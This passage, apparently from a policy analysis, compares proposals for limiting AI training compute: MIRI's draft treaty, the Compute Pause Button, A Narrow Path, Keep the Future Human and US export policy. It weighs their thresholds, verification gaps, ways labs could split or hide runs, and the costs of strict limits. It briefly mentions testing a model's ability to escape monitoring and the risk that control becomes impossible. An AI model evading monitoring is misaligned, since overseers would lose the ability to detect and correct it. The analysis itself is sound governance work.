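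Researchers at Google DeepMind have cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training to about a hundredth of the previous requirement, with comparable results, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore doubt that limits on linking chips will stay useful for long. A cap on operations per chip is similarly weak unless someone adds up the operations across all parts of a divided run.

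Even the lowest limits on cluster size allow training to be split among several clusters. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 35 percent of top speed performs about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Six such clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, and 23 could reach it in 90 days, if the distance between them did not reduce efficiency.

Besides MIRI's proposed cap on memory, *The Closing Window* suggests registering even smaller clusters, asking internet providers to look for the traffic between sites, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. Registering smaller clusters would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

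### Five published or existing packages

Four proposals set explicit limits on training compute, and *How to Catch a GPU* compares their limits and tools. The four are *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; the Compute Pause Button, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; and a draft treaty by MIRI. Current US policy is a fifth package, with a different aim.

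| Package | Limit on training | Main tools | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | Registration of clusters, inspectors, limits on research, sanctions, force as a last resort | Needs China and the United States to agree on enforcement |
| Compute Pause Button | Ban above 10^25 | Controls built into chips, export controls, production limits, customer checks | No search for hidden chips; the strongest tools do not exist yet |
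| *A Narrow Path* | Ban above 10^27; license above 10^25 | Licenses, inspectors, shutdown switches, customer checks, satellite images | No export controls on chips; no tracking of chip production |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban above 10^27; license above 10^25 | Licenses, cryptographic proof of training, shutdown switches, production tracking | No inspectors; no search for hidden chips |
| US policy, December 2026 | None on total training compute | Export controls, limits on renting abroad, penalties | American developers face no limit; few officers abroad |

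MIRI's draft is the only one of the five that combines a serious attempt at denial, inspection of known sites, a search for hidden ones and penalties between states. It also reaches the furthest. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP and requires owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored building. The treaty's technical body could test new models and lower the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval.

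That council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it would act only by unanimous consent. Since it also approves challenge inspections, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The cluster limit also fits poorly with the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in about three weeks, so a laboratory could cross the threshold on unmonitored chips. Reaching the 10^24 FLOP ban on the same chips would take more than five years.

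The Compute Pause Button puts most of its effort into denial. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more optimistic than Ansari. They think firmware licenses could limit a chip's use within about a year, although a skilled owner could probably defeat them. Locking a model, so that its weights stay encrypted until an outside body releases a key, would take one to five years and would not stop the developer from misusing the model.

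Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a useful response to falling compute requirements. An expert panel would lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier results on a broad set of tests with less compute. Someone would have to build such a model first, so the limit would always lag behind the best algorithms.

Both proposals with a ban at 10^27 FLOP allow far larger runs. In 2025 an analyst at Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 chips, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, so the ban would have stopped almost nobody. Most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than a tenth as much compute, though many would still have needed a license if they exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

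Both proposals also limit the speed of a cluster, and those limits may matter more. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, about the speed of 10,000 H100s. Running at 35 percent of top speed, a cluster at that limit would do about 10^26 FLOP in a year, a tenth of what the ban on total compute allows. *Keep the Future Human* sets the speed limit ten times higher, so its fastest lawful cluster could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 11 months.

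Falling compute requirements would also weaken the licensing threshold. If they fell sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a developer could then train it without a license.

In the model's terms, US policy spends nearly all of its budget on denying access to chips. If the model's six firms were American, this policy could not deter them, because they would be breaking no law. Adding a domestic training limit and a few well-chosen inspections would probably prevent more dangerous runs than spending the same money on tighter export controls. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that most would-be violators are solvent firms, which nobody has checked.

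### Limits on effort instead of size

Some recent proposals would limit AI development without capping individual training runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its computing work and publish audited totals. In their example, a company that spends 66 percent of its compute on making models more capable would cut that share to 20 percent and use 51 percent to serve customers. Developers find better algorithms through experiments, so limiting this share could also slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which a cap on run size does not address.

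Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. With stronger auditing, they think they could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's compute, a company with a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them, enough for a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The method would suit a general slowdown among companies that mostly want to comply, but it would be a weak defense against a single forbidden run.

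According to IT之家, Kaplan favors combining several checks over relying on any one number. He would test the finished model and its ability to escape monitoring, station auditors inside companies, and delay a laboratory's use of a new model to help build the next one. These checks would catch a capable model trained with little compute. But they depend on the developer's cooperation, so they could not replace access controls against a shell company or a hostile state.

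### The case against strict limits

Strict limits would stop a lot of harmless work. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would forbid training a new model with as much compute as DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10^24) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both of which anybody can already download. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's proposal, concedes that the treaty would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The treaty would let people keep using existing models and make exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

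MIRI defends the low threshold on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that better algorithms will make runs of 10^24 FLOP more powerful each year. It also argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. That argument is persuasive to readers who accept roughly that probability, but someone who puts the danger at one in 100,000 would want to know much more about the benefits lost.

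Opponents also say that a country that limits itself will lose its lead. MIRI agrees that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk is more hopeful about slowing down, rather than stopping. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if its laboratories could not copy American models and methods. When American laboratories release new models more slowly, Chinese ones have less to learn from. This makes a modest domestic limit easier to defend, but it does little to support the case for a decades-long ban, which needs rivals to join.

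If a treaty lets countries keep their chips, they could quickly start a banned training run. Under MIRI's draft, a country accused of a violation has five days to answer, and 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in less time. MIRI considered having the chips destroyed, after which a country might need a decade to rebuild, but chose the milder treaty to preserve the uses of existing AI. That treaty relies on strong verification and the will to enforce it.

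Critics' most principled objection is to the limits on research, which they say an authoritarian government could abuse. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict work on better training methods, distributed training and more efficient AI chips, and would have governments interview researchers about their work. MIRI answers that without the treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system, which would concentrate power far more. Even if that is right, the monitoring would still be open to abuse. Narrow legal authority and public reporting on how officials use it would help, but governments would find these safeguards harder to maintain than to promise.

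MIRI's practical argument for the restrictions is harder to rebut. Even at the slower rate of algorithmic progress it assumes, threefold a year, home computers would eventually be capable of dangerous training. Progress also comes in jumps, and by one estimate the transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. A treaty that limited compute but left research free could therefore delay dangerous training by a few years at most, unless progress slowed for some other reason.

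*The Closing Window* argues against waiting until the danger is clearer, because several losses would be almost impossible to reverse. Researchers cannot unlearn an algorithm, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Since a few chips can run a finished model, an authority that acted after training would have to watch far more computers. Control may also become impossible without warning.

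This supports preparing for limits more than it supports banning large runs now. The paper recommends tracking existing chips, encouraging small buyers to rent compute instead of owning chips, restricting exports of chipmaking machines, and requiring developers to report what their models can do. These steps cost much less than a halt and would be useful for almost any later limit. Moving small buyers to the cloud would also leave fewer small sites to search, but it would give a few cloud companies more control over who can use AI chips.
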